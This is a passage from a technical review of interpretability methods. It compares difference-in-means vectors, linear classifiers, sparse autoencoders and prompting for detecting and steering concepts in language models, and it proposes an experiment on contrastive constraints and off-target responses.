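where z′ is the activation that supplies the new value. In the three-neuron layer, let z be a casual French note, (1, 0, 0), and z′ a formal English letter, (0.6, 0.8, 0). With the clean reading vector, the result is (0.36, 0.48, 0), which has no French but a formality of 0.6. If we read with the clean vector and make the change along the writing direction, the result is (0, 0, 0), which is neither French nor formal, as it should be. A low isolation score may therefore mean that one vector is doing two jobs, rather than that it detects two concepts.

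Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap in their tests with four known concepts. In most of their sparse autoencoders, an entry that helped to predict one concept did little to predict the others, but steering often affected other concepts too. Besides the selectivity ratio described earlier, they calculated a ratio that measures how much a concept responds to entries meant for others. The selectivity ratio depends on how many concept values the researchers measure. With eight unrelated values, a ratio of 0.5 means that each unintended effect is on average a quarter as large as the intended one.

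The researchers also steered with two entries at once. The combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so interactions between the entries don't explain the spillover. Raising the correlation between two concept values in the autoencoders' training data from 0.1 to 0.9 didn't consistently make steering less selective, and average selectivity rose in four of six comparisons. But these averages cover all the concepts, so they could hide a worse separation of the two correlated ones.

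### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

Four concepts are enough to study side effects in detail, but too few to compare methods across the range of things a language model represents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The supervised methods trained on 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept.

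The detection test includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a sense that doesn't belong to the concept. For the concept "financial institutions", a hard negative could mention the bank of a river. In the steering test, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2, separately for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

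| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means was better than the sparse autoencoder at both detection and steering. Most of the detection gap came from choosing the wrong dictionary entry, since using labelled examples to choose one raised the autoencoder's score from 0.695 to 0.917. This didn't improve steering. The linear classifier detected concepts about as well as the difference in means but steered much less effectively, which is another reason to test detection and steering separately.

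A high detection score here is weak evidence of a single-concept vector. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to separate the positives from the negatives. Authorship is also a confound in both the training and test sets, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model wrote the ordinary negatives. A vector that detected only which model wrote the text would rank every positive above every ordinary negative, but it would do no better than chance against the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. If a third of the negatives were hard, its AUROC would still be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83.

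Later work improved the steering results for sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes entries that respond to words in the input from entries that affect the words the model produces. Few entries did both well. One entry responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary".

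To find entries that affect the output, the researchers amplify each one while the model reads a neutral phrase and check whether the words most closely aligned with the entry's dictionary direction become likely. Keeping only entries that passed a strict threshold gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.322 and 0.158 for the difference in means.

This overturns the conclusion that sparse autoencoders are inherently poor at steering, but it doesn't establish that they steer better than a difference in means. The filter removes concepts whose entries steer badly, while the average for the difference in means includes every concept. Without the filter, Arad and colleagues got scores of 0.293 and 0.387, well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported, so part of the improvement came from other differences between the two experiments.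 A fair comparison would use both methods on the concepts that pass the filter.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched dictionary entries to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these entries worked about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional weight matrices. Steering remained less effective than prompting. Adding the output test from Arad and colleagues helped only modestly, so a well-matched label was already a good guide to an entry's effect.

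Prompting also improved when the tags replaced the original labels, which shows that the tags were easier targets. More importantly for polysemanticity, none of these steering scores measures which other concepts change. An answer can mention baseball, address the question and read fluently while also becoming more American, more casual or more competitive.

### Agreement with human labels

Datasets with human labels for many concepts can help reveal off-target responses, but the result depends on how researchers match labels to vectors. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares two matching methods for image models. One-to-one matching pairs each label with the dictionary entry that agrees with it best. Many-to-one matching pairs each label with a small group of entries and counts the concept as present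 if any of them is active.

The second procedure picks an entry that agrees well with the label, giving more weight to avoiding false detections than to finding every example. It then sets aside the examples that entry has found and looks for another entry to cover the rest. It repeats this step until another entry no longer improves the match or, in the main experiments, until it has three entries.

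To see how the verdicts can differ, suppose 10 birds have only a yellow head and 10 have only a yellow throat. One entry responds to all 20. Three narrower entries respond to 4, 3 and 3 of the yellow-headed birds and to nothing else. For "yellow head", the broad entry has an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.57 for the best narrow one, so one-to-one matching assigns the label to the broad entry. If it also assigns "yellow throat" to that entry, the entry has two labels and looks polysemantic.

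Many-to-one matching starts with the narrow entry that covers four birds, because it makes no false detections, and then adds the other two. Together the three match "yellow head" perfectly, so the dictionary now appears to split the concept among them instead of mixing it with another. The broad entry hasn't changed, and "yellow" describes it well. It looked polysemantic only because the list of labels didn't include yellow in general.

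Klotz and colleagues also suggest that several labels can share a "yellow" entry under many-to-one matching, with other entries supplying the body part. But their rule joins entries with "or", so adding an entry can recover missed examples but can't remove false detections. The rule therefore can't represent "yellow head", which requires both properties, because "yellow or head" includes every yellow bird.

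A match may still reflect a confounding concept, so the researchers also edited images to change one attribute, such as a bird's breast pattern from solid to spotted. After checking the edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, with one kind of object removed from one scene in each pair. They measured how often the matched entries switched on or off as expected. Untrained autoencoders scored near zero on this test, unlike on several common measures.

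Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For one type of autoencoder trained on birds, agreement with the labels kept rising up to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary offers more chances to find an entry that happens to match a label.

The edits can also be used to measure off-target response. Entries matched to untouched attributes changed in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but with 40 untouched attributes, a 21% rate would mean about eight unwanted changes per edit. Some of these changes may come from imperfect editing, since people rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check. The measure records only whether an entry is active, so it does not capture changes in strength.

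### The model's response to small perturbations

Human labels can't show whether a direction affects the network's computation. A network that uses superposition has to tolerate cross-talk, so later layers should suppress small disturbances in most directions. The hypothesis is that a smaller disturbance is enough to affect later layers when it lies along a real concept direction, because the network has to carry that information forward.

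Researchers have begun to test this in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They computed difference-in-means vectors between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female, using 30 matched prompts for each side of a pair. They then gradually rotated the early-layer activations of ten new prompts along each vector, keeping the length of the activations constant, and measured the resulting change near the end of the network.

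The experiment compared the contrastive vectors with two baselines: sparse autoencoder directions, usually those most active on the prompt, and differences between the activations of random web texts. These differences are a more demanding comparison than arbitrary directions because real activations vary along them. The contrastive vectors produced a response at much smaller angles than either baseline, and the autoencoder directions behaved much like the random-text differences. The result held when the researchers let the length vary, measured the change in the model's predictions, or started from a later layer.

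This is preliminary evidence that contrastive vectors point along directions the network uses, but not that each vector represents one concept. A vector that combined French and formality could also provoke an early response, because it would carry information that later layers use. To test for mixing, researchers would have to compare pure and deliberately mixed vectors at the same angle and measure which concepts changed.

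### An experiment on constraints and sparsity

None of these tests varies the number or kind of contrastive constraints. The experiment that is missing could use the sentence generator from Mueller and colleagues, with its four labelled concepts and adjustable correlations. Let past tense be the target and positive sentiment the confounding concept. Every condition would start from the same ten pairs, in which both concepts rise, and vary four things:

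| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Correlation between tense and sentiment in the source texts | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1 |
| Total number of pairs | 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 |
| Kind of pair added | Redundant, random, correlation-breaking |
| Choice of vector | Smallest L1 norm, smallest length, difference in means |

Redundant pairs would repeat the concept changes of the original ten pairs in slightly different words. Random pairs would come from the source texts and be ordered by tense. In the correlation-breaking pairs, tense would rise while sentiment fell from positive, either one step to neutral or two steps to negative.

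Experiments should vary the number and kind of pairs separately. If 10% of random pairs involve sentiment, a set of 10 has a 65% chance of containing at least one such pair, and a set of 100 almost certainly does. An improvement from 10 pairs to 100 could therefore come from one informative pair rather than from the other 89 added.

The vector with the smallest L1 norm and the vector with the smallest Euclidean length would both have to give every pair a score of at least 1, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the L1 norm. If no vector satisfies all the pairs, the researchers should allow violations under the same penalty for both methods and report how many occur. They should also repeat the calculation after randomly rotating the activations, to see whether any benefit of the L1 norm depends on how the network arranges concepts across neurons.

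To score a vector, the researchers would use new pairs that differ in only one of the four concepts. For each concept other than tense, they would calculate

off-target response = |average score change for that concept| / |average score change for tense|.

Researchers should report the three values separately, because their sum grows with the number of concepts tested. If tense barely changes the score, they should report that the vector failed to detect tense instead of giving a very large ratio. They should also report accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs to show how often a mixed vector would pass the usual test. A separate steering test would show whether the vectors that detect tense most cleanly also change it most cleanly.

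The same measurements could show how much the constraints themselves limit mixing. Among vectors with a fixed response to tense and a limited L1 norm, a linear program can find the one that responds most strongly to sentiment while satisfying every pair. Adding redundant pairs should barely lower this maximum response, while adding pairs that break the correlation between tense and sentiment should lower it. If the network represents sentiment roughly linearly, pairs in which sentiment falls by two steps should lower it more than pairs in which it falls by one.

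The chosen vector could behave differently from this maximum, because a few correlation-breaking pairs may switch the L1 solution from sentiment to tense, as in the earlier two-neuron example. If redundant pairs reduced the off-target response as much as correlation-breaking pairs did, that would support the view that adding constraints helps in itself. If only correlation-breaking pairs reduced it, researchers should focus on choosing pairs rather than collecting more of them.

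A chess version of the test could use Leela Chess Zero, whose network is public, and plans whose main idea is known. It would increase the number of inferior lines from one to six while keeping the total number of constraints the same. Half of the plans should involve one concept and the other half two, to test whether more lines help only when a single concept explains the plan.
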